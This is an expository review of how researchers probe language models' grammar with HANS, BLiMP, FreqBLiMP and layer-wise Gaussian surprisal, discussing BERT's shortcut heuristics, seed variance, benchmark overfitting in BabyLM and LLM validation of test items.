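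HANS has two labels instead of three. It combines "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment" because it can be hard to decide between them. For example, if the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" might be true, which suggests "neutral", but the premise also gives some reason to think it is false, which suggests "contradiction".

### The scores

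Half of the 30,000 pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" has an average accuracy of 50%. A model that guesses at random also averages about 50%. Their accuracy on each half distinguishes them, because the first model gets 100% on the entailment pairs and 0% on the others, while the second gets about 50% on both.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on both datasets. The Decomposable Attention model ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN receives a parse tree along with each sentence. The fourth was BERT, then a state-of-the-art model for MNLI. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

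| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT was right on 97% of the entailed pairs in HANS and 12% of the others, so it answered "entailment" almost every time. The six HANS categories are the same size, so its overall score works out at about 55%, which on its own would suggest that BERT was mostly guessing. BERT can't have answered "entailment" that often on MNLI, where a model that always gave the same answer would score around a third. It did so on HANS because every HANS hypothesis takes its words from the premise.

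The breakdown separates the three heuristics from each other less well. A model that followed only the broadest one, lexical overlap, would produce the same pattern in all six columns. The Decomposable Attention model must be doing something like this, since it has no access to word order. BERT's results are less regular and vary by template. It got 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the hypothesis only swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

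People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, even after the team discarded 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions, while similar workers scored 92% on MNLI. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97% on HANS. Unlike the models, the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and the rest (77%), so carelessness or difficulty explains their mistakes better than a word-overlap rule does.

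### Architecture or training data

BERT probably failed on swapped subjects and objects because of its training on MNLI. Earlier work had found that BERT did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had the grammatical information but had not learned from MNLI how to use it for inference.

To test this, they added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the MNLI training set, an increase of about 8%. The retrained BERT scored essentially 100% in all six categories and 84.4% on MNLI, up from 84.1%. So the architecture can handle these sentences, but BERT might have memorised the templates rather than learned to infer.

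The team therefore left some templates out of the extra training data and tested BERT on those. It did well on several, including swapped subjects and objects, where it now scored 100%. But its accuracy on entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" entailing "The tourists supported the authors", fell from 100% to 0% after training in which every passive had the answer "non-entailment". BERT had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, that a passive premise means "non-entailment". On other researchers' comparison sentences, the extra training raised its accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. A high HANS score is thus much weaker evidence once a developer has trained on HANS-like sentences.

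### One hundred copies of BERT

The 2019 results came from one trained copy of each model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, starting from the same pre-trained BERT each time. The random seed changed only the initial weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples.

On MNLI, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. On the HANS pairs with swapped subjects and objects, the copies' scores ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. The range was wider, from 4% to 76%, for pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager".

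These copies would look practically the same on a leaderboard. A single HANS breakdown could also mislead readers if they took it as a description of BERT in general. The copy in the original study scored 0% on swaps, but that result depends heavily on chance, and with a luckier seed the team might have reported that BERT gets most of them right. No copy exceeded 4% on the non-entailed passives, so that weakness seems to come from the combination of BERT and MNLI.

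McCoy and colleagues favour the explanation that training has many equally good places to stop. If training is a walk downhill across a landscape of error, the landscape has many valleys of about the same depth, and small accidents decide which one a copy ends up in. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that fits this explanation: Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that relied on word overlap and the copies that used syntax lie in separate valleys.

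### Larger and newer models

Newer language models can attempt HANS from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MNLI. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that this 530-billion-parameter model scored 51.6% with no worked examples in its prompt, 60.0% with one, and 73.2% with several. The much smaller GPT-2 stayed near 50% however many examples it was given, so the larger model had a clear advantage only when the prompt included examples.

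*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 and Mistral models before instruction tuning. The models did poorly without examples and much better with even one, and the larger models did best. Memorisation probably doesn't explain this, because Madaan and colleagues found almost no eight-token strings from HANS in the training data of two models they had built themselves. The worked examples still complicate the result, since they show the model what kind of sentence to expect.

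The latest HANS result for a large commercial model seems to be from Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* Without worked examples, GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. Its HANS score is far above BERT's and also above that of the crowdworkers in the original study, but still below the linguists'. The 82% is again an average, so it could mean 82% on both halves, or 100% on the entailed pairs and 64% on the others, in which case some of the old bias would remain.

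Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o each sentence together with an Abstract Meaning Representation, a diagram of who does what to whom. Its HANS score rose to 87%, while its MNLI score fell to 75%. The diagrams raised the HANS score without improving GPT-4o's grasp of meaning. They exaggerated small differences between the two sentences, which pushed GPT-4o towards answering "non-entailment", a useful bias on HANS.

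GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a HANS score for its current successors, which may well do better. Small models still have trouble with HANS. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 52.3%, even with worked examples. In *UNMASK* (2026), a standard BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. Anyone who still fine-tunes BERT for natural language inference is likely to have the same problem.

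### Which models to probe

The 2019 scores do not show that language models in general cannot tell a subject from an object. Samuel Bowman, one of MNLI's creators, warned against this kind of claim in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He looked at ten randomly chosen conference papers from 2021 that analysed pre-trained models. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. Comparing such papers with the latest benchmark scores sets the weaknesses of old models against the successes of new ones. On a small test of common-sense reasoning in SuperGLUE, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa reached 96%.

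Bowman thinks such mistakes do practical harm. If researchers tell a company that its system cannot understand language, and the company can see that the system works, it has little reason to believe them when they warn that the system is biased. Bowman therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

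The HANS result is for a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, which is now outdated. The test set is adversarial in a limited sense, because McCoy and colleagues designed the sentences to defeat particular heuristics but did not select sentences that BERT had got wrong. Bowman's sharpest criticism is of datasets built by selecting examples that a model gets wrong, on which a model can score 0% whatever its general ability.

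Li accepts that presenting BERT's deficiencies as those of language models in general can be misleading, but argues that probing work will stay relevant because its main contribution is its methods. Running an existing probe on a new model takes far less effort than inventing another. HANS supports this, since researchers have used the same sentences to test models that did not exist in 2019. The transfer was not entirely smooth, however, because Megatron-Turing's score varied by more than 20 points with the number of examples in the prompt, a choice that did not arise in the original study.

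Someone still has to rerun the old tests on each new model, and apparently nobody has run HANS on the latest ones. Bowman suggests building such analyses into leaderboards so that new models get them more or less automatically.

Even when researchers do rerun a probe, they may not be able to explain why two models differ. In Li's thesis, the multilingual model XLM-R was worse than another, mBERT, at judging how similar a word's noun and verb uses are, and Li had no satisfactory explanation. Models differ in features like their training task and architecture, which have no obvious connection to linguistic concepts. Li proposes training many variants of a model that differ in one respect at a time. Researchers would probably also need several runs of each variant, because the random seed alone could produce a gap of 60 points on subject-object swaps among the 100 copies of BERT.

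## BLiMP: minimal pairs of sentences, and their later use as a benchmark

BERT's failures on HANS probably came from its fine-tuning on MNLI. Minimal pairs avoid this problem because they test a model without fine-tuning. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one acceptable and one not, and the researcher checks which one the model assigns a higher probability to. BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 such pairs, was released in 2019 to test what models have learned about English grammar. Since 2023 a competition has also used it to score models, so it is a good test of Li's distinction between probes and leaderboards.

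### Agreement across intervening nouns

The method goes back to work on subject-verb agreement. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, studied sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where a singular noun stands between a plural subject and its verb. They call such a noun an attractor.

They took about 1.35 million present-tense verbs from Wikipedia and trained a small LSTM to predict, from the words before each verb, whether it would be singular or plural. The network was wrong only 0.83% of the time, but a version given only the common nouns was wrong just 4.2% of the time. Most ordinary sentences therefore hardly test syntax. On harder sentences, with four attractors before the verb, the full network was wrong 17.6% of the time, while a noun-only network was wrong up to 84% of the time.

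Linzen and colleagues then tested language models by comparing the probabilities of the verb's two forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Their small model had an overall error rate of 6.8% and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A Google model with about a billion parameters was wrong on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network needs direct training on grammar, because predicting the next word does not teach it enough. But according to the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), Gulordava and colleagues found in 2018 that LSTMs trained only to predict the next word were highly accurate on agreement in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

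Wikipedia is a convenient source of sentences for testing subject-verb agreement, since a program can make any correct sentence incorrect by changing the verb. Few other grammar rules allow this. In 2018, Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen generated their own sentences, so they could also test reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items (words like "ever", which normally need a negation or something similar nearby). They also compared the probabilities of whole sentences rather than single verbs. But their vocabulary had fewer than 200 items, and they covered only a few phenomena.

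### How BLiMP works

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, extended this approach to most of the recurring topics in syntax textbooks that can be tested with minimal pairs. Linguists wrote the templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words to produce 67 paradigms of 1,000 pairs each. Each paradigm tests one contrast in one way, and the paradigms form 12 groups called phenomena. Linguists have no agreed list of core phenomena, and *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) counts 13 in the same 67 paradigms.

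The program sometimes produces odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes the templates for often producing implausible sentences with little variety in structure.

A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher total log-probability, and its score is the percentage of pairs it passes. Take "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". With made-up natural logarithms, and treating each word as one token, the sums might be:

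| | These | casseroles | disgust(s) | Kayla | . | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | −5.0 | −11.0 | −9.0 | −8.0 | −1.0 | −34.0 |
| Unacceptable | −5.0 | −11.0 | −10.5 | −7.6 | −1.0 | −35.1 |

The model passes, since −34.0 is higher than −35.1. The first two words cannot affect the result because they have the same context in both sentences, but the words after the verb can. If "Kayla" had a log-probability of −6.0 after "disgusts", the unacceptable sentence would total −33.5 and the model would fail, even though it gave the right verb a higher probability. Warstadt and colleagues therefore also tried comparing only the critical word, where the pairs allowed it. The averages were similar, but Transformer-XL did much worse on agreement when they compared whole sentences.

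BLiMP tested four models. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two of them and of individual crowdworkers, who chose between the same kinds of sentences. The slash separates the acceptable version from the unacceptable one.

| Phenomenon | Example | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself. | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark. | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
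| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself. | 73.5 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Control and raising | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping. | 67.0 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs. | 85.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Ellipsis | …one important book and Stacey cleans a few. / …one book and Stacey cleans a few important. | 67.6 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Filler-gap | Brett knew what / that many waiters find. | 73.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
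| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle. | 89.1 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over. | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys. | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla. | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
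| **All pairs** | | **69.8** | **81.5** | **88.6** |

A model that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 61.2% overall, so local word patterns are not enough to solve BLiMP. GPT-2 was about as good as people on agreement but 14 points worse on islands, the parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot be moved. It was also weak on quantifiers and argument structure. These results show where the model fails, which is what Madsen and colleagues require of an explanation.

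Even these categories can be too broad. GPT-2 scores 89% on subject-verb agreement, but its accuracy drops by 22 points when an attractor comes between the subject and the verb. The filler-gap average, 81.3% for GPT-2, combines two opposite results. A question word like "what" needs a gap later in the sentence, where an object would normally be. All the models more or less managed to reject sentences in which "what" has no gap, such as "Ann knew what the waiters found the key", but they failed on sentences with a gap and no question word, like the one in the table. Warstadt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not learned the general rule linking question words to gaps.

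Twenty people each judged five pairs from every BLiMP paradigm. Individually, they agreed with the official answer 88.6% of the time, but their majority vote agreed with it on 96.4% of pairs. A model that scores 90% has therefore reached human level by the first measure but not by the second.

### Perplexity and grammar

The usual way to compare language models was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal per token:

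perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

The formula uses natural logarithms. If surprisal is measured in bits, perplexity is 2 raised to the mean surprisal. The acceptable casserole sentence has a total surprisal of 34.0 over five tokens, so its mean is 6.8 and its perplexity is about 900. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 900 equally likely tokens. The unacceptable version has a perplexity of about 1,120. In a long text, few words depend on a difficult point of grammar, so a model can lower its perplexity a great deal by predicting names and topics better.

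Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, tested how closely perplexity and grammar go together. They trained four kinds of neural network, and a simple word-counting model, on between 1 and 42 million tokens of newspaper text. They then ran the models on 34 test suites, now part of a collection called SyntaxGym, most of which have stricter pass conditions than BLiMP. One suite uses four versions of each sentence, for example:

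- A: "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home"
- B: the same, but with "forgotten" in place of "kicked"
- C: the same as A, but with "who was kicked"
- D: the same as B, but with "who was forgotten"

People stumble over "found" in A because they have taken "kicked" as the main verb. Neither "forgotten" nor "who was kicked" can be misread that way. To pass an item, a model must assign lower surprisal to "found" in B and C than in A, and the difference in surprisal between C and D must be smaller than the difference between A and B. The critical word is the same in all four sentences, so its frequency cannot explain a pass. Random guessing would pass only about a quarter of the items across the suites.

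Perplexity was a poor guide to these results. On the largest corpus, the plain LSTM had a lower perplexity (57) than a network that also learned from parse trees (70). But the LSTM was the weakest neural model on the syntactic tests, and models that had learned from parse trees generally did better than the others. The type of network affected syntactic scores more than the amount of training text did. These models are tiny by current standards, so the finding does not show how far perplexity and syntactic performance diverge in a model trained on trillions of words.

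Warstadt and colleagues found a milder form of the same thing when they retrained their LSTM on growing amounts of Wikipedia. As its perplexity fell from 595 to 53, its BLiMP score rose, but very unevenly across grammatical phenomena. Each doubling of the training text added about 6 points on anaphor agreement and less than half a point on islands. Lower perplexity went with better grammar overall, but it did not show which parts had improved.

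### What a sentence's probability can show

BLiMP's scoring is based on the assumption that the sentence in a pair to which a model assigns higher probability is the more grammatical one for that model. But Chomsky argued in 1957 that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would be scattered throughout any ranking by probability. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), Hu, Wilcox and colleagues agree with him but explain why comparing pairs can still work.

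They treat a sentence s as the result of somebody trying to express a message m, either grammatically (g = 1) or with a mistake (g = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. If mistakes are rare, the argument goes as follows:

1. Nearly all the probability of a grammatical sentence comes from its own message, so log P(s) ≈ log P(m).
2. An ungrammatical sentence s′ that is one mistake away from s usually comes from the same message, so log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A. Here ε is the small probability of a mistake, and A is roughly constant and reflects how many other mistakes and messages are nearby.
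3. Subtracting gives log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ −log ε − log A. The message has dropped out.

If ε × A is 0.001, the acceptable sentence is a thousand times as probable as its partner, whatever the two are about. But if the sentences don't convey matching messages, the difference in message can affect their probabilities more than the difference in grammar. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom discuss several moons. Comparing those two would make GPT-2 look bad at agreement for an unrelated reason.

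Hu and colleagues tested three predictions on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. The first was that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would be correlated, and they were. The second was that the difference between those probabilities would correlate with the difference in people's acceptability ratings, which it did in both languages. The third was that probability would be poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they were not paired. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. No score they tried had an AUC above 0.75, whereas the models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80% of matched pairs.

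Some of those scores corrected for length and word frequency, which also affect a sentence's probability. One correction, called SLOR, subtracts each word's overall log-frequency from its log-probability in context and then averages over the sentence:

SLOR(s) = (1/N) Σ [ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) − ln p(wᵢ)]

This helped somewhat, and so did averaging the log-probabilities. Neither correction removes the effect of a sentence's meaning on its probability, because a sentence can describe an unlikely event in common words.

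Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther argue that using pairs is unfair to people, who can judge a sentence on its own. They also argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. The derivation answers the argument about thresholds, since a good model of English should find a sentence about several moons improbable even if it is grammatical. The objection to pairs still limits what BLiMP can show. A pass means that the model is sensitive to a contrast, but not that it could judge whether a single sentence is acceptable. Li and Kim's results suggest that many models do contain the information needed for that judgment, but they found it in the hidden states.

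### From probe to target

BLiMP soon became part of general evaluations. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) includes it as a test scenario but scores it slightly differently, comparing log-probability per token. Researchers have since pooled BLiMP scores from many papers and tested whether representational probes can predict BLiMP scores.

Raising the BLiMP score became the aim in the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023. Entrants train language models on about as much text as a child might hear or read, up to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The organisers want cheaper training methods and evidence about how children learn grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best entries and found that the highest BLiMP scores were 81% in the small track and 86% in the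 large one. Both came from GPT-BERT, which combines masked and left-to-right training. This is close to the 88.6% that individual crowdworkers scored.

Bazin and colleagues doubt that these scores reveal much about children. Only about 19% of GPT-BERT's training text was transcribed speech. GPT-2 models got the same BLiMP score whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or of Wikipedia, so the benchmark gave entrants little reason to make their data more like what children hear. Models of this size also do worse on constructions that children rarely hear. On PoSH-Bench, which tests such constructions with minimal pairs, a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% and was barely above chance at forming questions. This result came from a different model than the winner, GPT-BERT, so it does not show that GPT-BERT's 86% is specific to BLiMP.

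Researchers have also built sets like BLiMP for other languages, including Chinese, Russian, Dutch and Quebec French. The largest extension, MultiBLiMP, covers 101 languages. It derives its pairs from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with their grammatical structure marked. Native speakers did not check the pairs, and for many of these languages, checking would be slow and expensive.

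### Rare words

BLiMP uses mostly common words, so a model might pass because it has often seen similar phrases. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt all 67 paradigms three times, once each with common, rare and very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives. Each version has 67,000 pairs. The very rare words occur about once in every 6 million to 60 million words of text. One pair from the rare version is "All fitters are lauded by most laymen" and "All fitters are toiled by most laymen".

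They tested seven models without instruction tuning, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, with up to 72 billion parameters. The models assigned much lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words, but their average accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 76.0%. They had evidently learned something more general than familiar word combinations.

The change in accuracy again varied widely across paradigms. Accuracy on one of the two passive paradigms fell by 14 points. A model can reliably reject "are toiled by" only if it has learned that "toil" takes no object, and it has had few chances to learn this about a rare verb. Accuracy also fell on reflexive pronouns that depend on a noun's gender. But it rose by 9 points on agreement across a relative clause containing a distracting noun, perhaps because common words had misleading associations. White and Arase conclude that rare words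 lower accuracy mainly where the answer depends on information about the particular word, and much less where an ending like "-s" gives the answer.

The decline reflects a real weakness in the models, but part of it comes from the test itself. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. In the paradigms that White and Arase had picked because models got worse on them, the speakers could not decide on 16% of the pairs with common words and 33% of those with very rare ones. Keeping only the pairs that at least two speakers supported reduced the decline on these paradigms from 6.7 points to 4.2 when the models were tested with yes-or-no questions.

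The study also found that comparing sentence probabilities on BLiMP can understate a chat model's grammatical ability. Instruction tuning reduced the largest Gemma model's accuracy from 77% to 59% by this method, but the tuned model scored 88% when White and Arase asked it whether each sentence was acceptable. The effect of tuning varied across models, with Qwen losing about a point and Llama gaining one.

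### Language models as judges of the test items

If native speakers are too expensive, a language model could check the pairs instead. Tang and Qu (2026) tried this with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. They used 348 BLiMP pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12. In 5.5% of the BLiMP pairs and 6.6% of the French ones, at most half the judges had chosen the sentence labeled correct.

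When the models had to choose the better sentence of each BLiMP pair, they agreed with the human majority about 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose official answer people rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%. In the pair "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", half of the judges rejected the official answer, which is the first sentence, but every model chose it. A validator that nearly always picks the official answer will look accurate as long as most of the official answers are right.

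The validator models also flagged some good pairs, which tended to be harder for other models. Tang and Qu scored ten smaller open models on the pairs that people supported. These models did 18.9 points worse on the pairs that the main validator, Gemini, had flagged than on those it had accepted. The gap was in the same direction for all 70 combinations of tested model and validator. Pairs that a single human judge flagged were also harder, but only by 13.7 points. The most likely explanation is that the validators and the tested models learned from similar text and have the same weaknesses, although Tang and Qu did not test this directly.

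Removing every pair Gemini flagged raised the tested models' scores by 5.6 points, whereas removing the same number of random pairs made no difference. In a Dutch replication, with the whole procedure fixed in advance, the gap was 13.4 points and scores rose by 1.6 points. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, with at most 2 of the 45 pairs of models trading places. The filtered benchmark would therefore work almost as well for a leaderboard, but it would lack many of the items most useful for finding where the models fail.

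### Probing with a test that people compete on

BLiMP was both a probe and a benchmark from the start. Warstadt and colleagues designed it to give each model a single overall score, like GLUE, as well as a breakdown by phenomenon. Li cites it as an example of linguistic probing and calls it a benchmark in the same sentence. Its purpose changed with BabyLM, whose entrants build models to do well on it. Li holds that building a model to do well on a probe is less important than understanding the models people already use.

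This has made the overall score harder to interpret. White and Arase's seven models average 79.7% on the original BLiMP, six points below GPT-BERT, which was trained on 100 million words. Yet few people would conclude that GPT-BERT knows English better than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Part of the difference may be that masked models tend to score higher on BLiMP, perhaps because they can use the words on both sides of the one they predict. Another part may be that researchers have spent years choosing designs by their BLiMP score.

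The damage is probably smaller than when McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on HANS templates and it learned a new shortcut. BabyLM entrants train their models on ordinary text, not on BLiMP's pairs, so the models cannot learn the templates directly. A low score on a paradigm is also as informative as before. If a model still fails on islands after its developers have worked to raise its score, the weakness is real, provided that native speakers agree with the answers. High scores have become less informative, because the developers might have picked, from many designs, one that happens to suit these sentences.

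The common-word version of FreqBLiMP offers a way to check GPT-BERT's 86% on BLiMP. It tests the same contrasts in newly generated sentences, and six of the seven models, none of them built for BabyLM, scored slightly lower on it than on the original. The median drop was 1.6 points. A much larger drop for GPT-BERT would suggest that its 86% reflects fit to BLiMP more than knowledge of English grammar.

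## Anomalous sentences and argument structure constructions in BERT-era models

A BLiMP score records which of two sentences a model assigns the higher probability, but not what kind of anomaly made the other less probable. "The cats won't eating the food" is ungrammatical, while "The cats won't bake the food" is grammatical but absurd, and a model might score both equally far below an acceptable sentence. Two studies in Li's thesis look inside models for differences that such scores miss. The first compares kinds of anomaly, and the second tests whether a model derives meaning from a sentence's structure as well as its verb.

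### Surprisal at each layer

A language model computes word probabilities only after its last layer, so it has no surprisal at, say, layer 4. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, built a substitute for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a third model of similar size. For each of the 12 layers they did the following:

1. Run 1,000 ordinary sentences from the British National Corpus through the frozen model and save the hidden state of every token.
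2. Fit a Gaussian (a bell curve in 768 dimensions) to these vectors, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
3. For each token in a new sentence, with hidden state y, compute G = −log p(y | μ, Σ).
4. Add up G over all the tokens in the sentence.

They call the result surprisal too, but it measures how unusual a hidden state is, not how improbable a word is. Written out, the score is

G = ½ (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) + constant

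The part after the ½ is the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations and corrected for correlations between dimensions. With a single dimension, a state one standard deviation from the mean would add 0.5 to the constant, and a state three standard deviations away would add 4.5. Simpler versions that ignored the correlations scored about 75% on BLiMP, compared with 83% for the full version on RoBERTa.

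That 83% is slightly better than GPT-2's score from ordinary probabilities, even though the Gaussian was fitted only to grammatical sentences. A probing classifier may learn the task itself from its labelled examples, which the Gaussian can't do because it has no labels. The best layer was the 9th in BERT, the 11th in RoBERTa and the 6th in XLNet. Accuracy fell sharply at the last layer of all three, probably because that layer specialises in predicting words.

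In the lower layers, the score mostly reflected word frequency. Rare words have hidden states far from the centre of the distribution, whatever sentence they are in. This effect weakened in higher layers, and Li and colleagues could not explain why.

### Three kinds of anomaly

They then assembled 12 sets of sentence pairs, three from BLiMP and nine from experiments on human readers, and sorted them into three types. A morphosyntactic anomaly is a wrong word form, as in "won't eating". A semantic anomaly breaks a verb's requirements for its subject or object, as in a plane laughing. A commonsense anomaly describes something unlikely or impossible in the real world, such as a hamster lifting a backpack.

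To compare the sets, they defined a surprisal gap for each layer:

gap = mean(d) / standard deviation(d)

Here d is the anomalous sentence's score minus the normal sentence's score. If the differences average 30 with a standard deviation of 20, the gap is 30/20 = 1.5. The gap measures how large and consistent the differences are, whereas accuracy counts a pair as correct however small the difference.

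In RoBERTa, most morphosyntactic sets had a clear gap by layer 3 or 4. The gap for semantic sets generally stayed small until about layer 9, and for commonsense sets it was near zero at every layer. However, in one semantic set, with sentences like "The pilot amazed the airplane", the gap appeared as early as in the morphosyntactic sets. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that something other than the distinction between syntax and semantics may explain where the gap appears. They note that brain researchers once linked one electrical response to semantic anomalies and another to syntactic ones, until later experiments found exceptions.

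In XLNet and BERT, by contrast, only morphosyntactic anomalies produced a gap, and semantic ones did not produce one at any layer. The early-then-late ordering therefore comes from just one of the three models.

### Comparison with the models' own predictions

Li and colleagues also hid the word that differed within each pair and checked whether the model gave the normal word a higher probability. The table shows RoBERTa's percentage accuracy by both methods. The normal version comes before the slash. The Gaussian scores come from layer 11.

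| Type | Example | Gaussian | Own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphosyntactic | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla. | 97.1 | 95.7 |
| Morphosyntactic | Craig explored that grocery store / stores. | 98.3 | 99.9 |
| Morphosyntactic | The cats won't eat / eating the food… | 100 | 100 |
| Semantic | Amanda was respected by some waitresses / picture. | 76.7 | 75.4 |
| Semantic | The pilot flew / amazed the airplane… | 93.2 | 95.5 |
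| Semantic | Corey's hamster explored / entertained a nearby backpack… | 94.4 | 100 |
| Semantic | The cats won't eat / bake the food… | 84.1 | 100 |
| Semantic | The plane… landed / laughed on the runway. | 90.6 | 98.1 |
| Commonsense | Corey's hamster explored / lifted a nearby backpack… | 75.0 | 45.0 |
| Commonsense | "Checkmate"… really good at chess / monopoly. | 58.3 | 87.5 |
| Commonsense | …which customer the waitress / which waitress the customer had served. | 43.2 | – |
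| Commonsense | Prosecutors accuse defendants / sheriffs… | 48.5 | 93.9 |

The prediction test and the Gaussian test did about equally well on morphosyntax, but the prediction test was usually better on meaning and much better on two of the commonsense sets. RoBERTa gave "defendants" a clearly higher probability than "sheriffs", yet its hidden states for the sentence with "sheriffs" looked normal. A model may therefore have the relevant knowledge even when the Gaussian test shows a gap of zero. Part of the difference may arise because the prediction test masks the odd word, while the Gaussian test includes it in the input.

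The sentences about the hamster lifting a backpack are an exception to the commonsense pattern, because the Gaussian beat chance on them and the model's own predictions did not. However, only about 20 pairs remained after Li and colleagues removed those with words outside a model's vocabulary. On subject-verb agreement, XLNet's own predictions were right on only 58.4% of the pairs, while the Gaussian got 82.7% right using XLNet's hidden states. Testing only the predictions would have underestimated the grammatical information in XLNet.

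The cat sentences best show what the method adds to an accuracy score. RoBERTa's predictions were 100% correct on both "eating" and "bake", so accuracies, even broken down by type, would show no difference between them. Li and colleagues' conclusion that models use separate mechanisms for different kinds of anomaly goes beyond their evidence, because they did not change any hidden states to see whether the predictions changed. They showed that the two kinds of error leave different traces in RoBERTa. This finding is about how the model works and identifies no weakness that a user would notice.

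### Syntax and meaning in newer models

Ian Tenney and colleagues had found a similar ordering in BERT in 2019 using edge probing, in which a classifier labels a stretch of text from its hidden states, for instance labeling "New York City" as a location. According to Li and colleagues, the 2019 study found that the middle layers contributed more to syntactic tasks and the upper layers more to semantic ones. However, the Gaussian method found no semantic gap in BERT, so the two studies only partly agree. Both the ordering and the layer numbers appear to depend on the model and the test.

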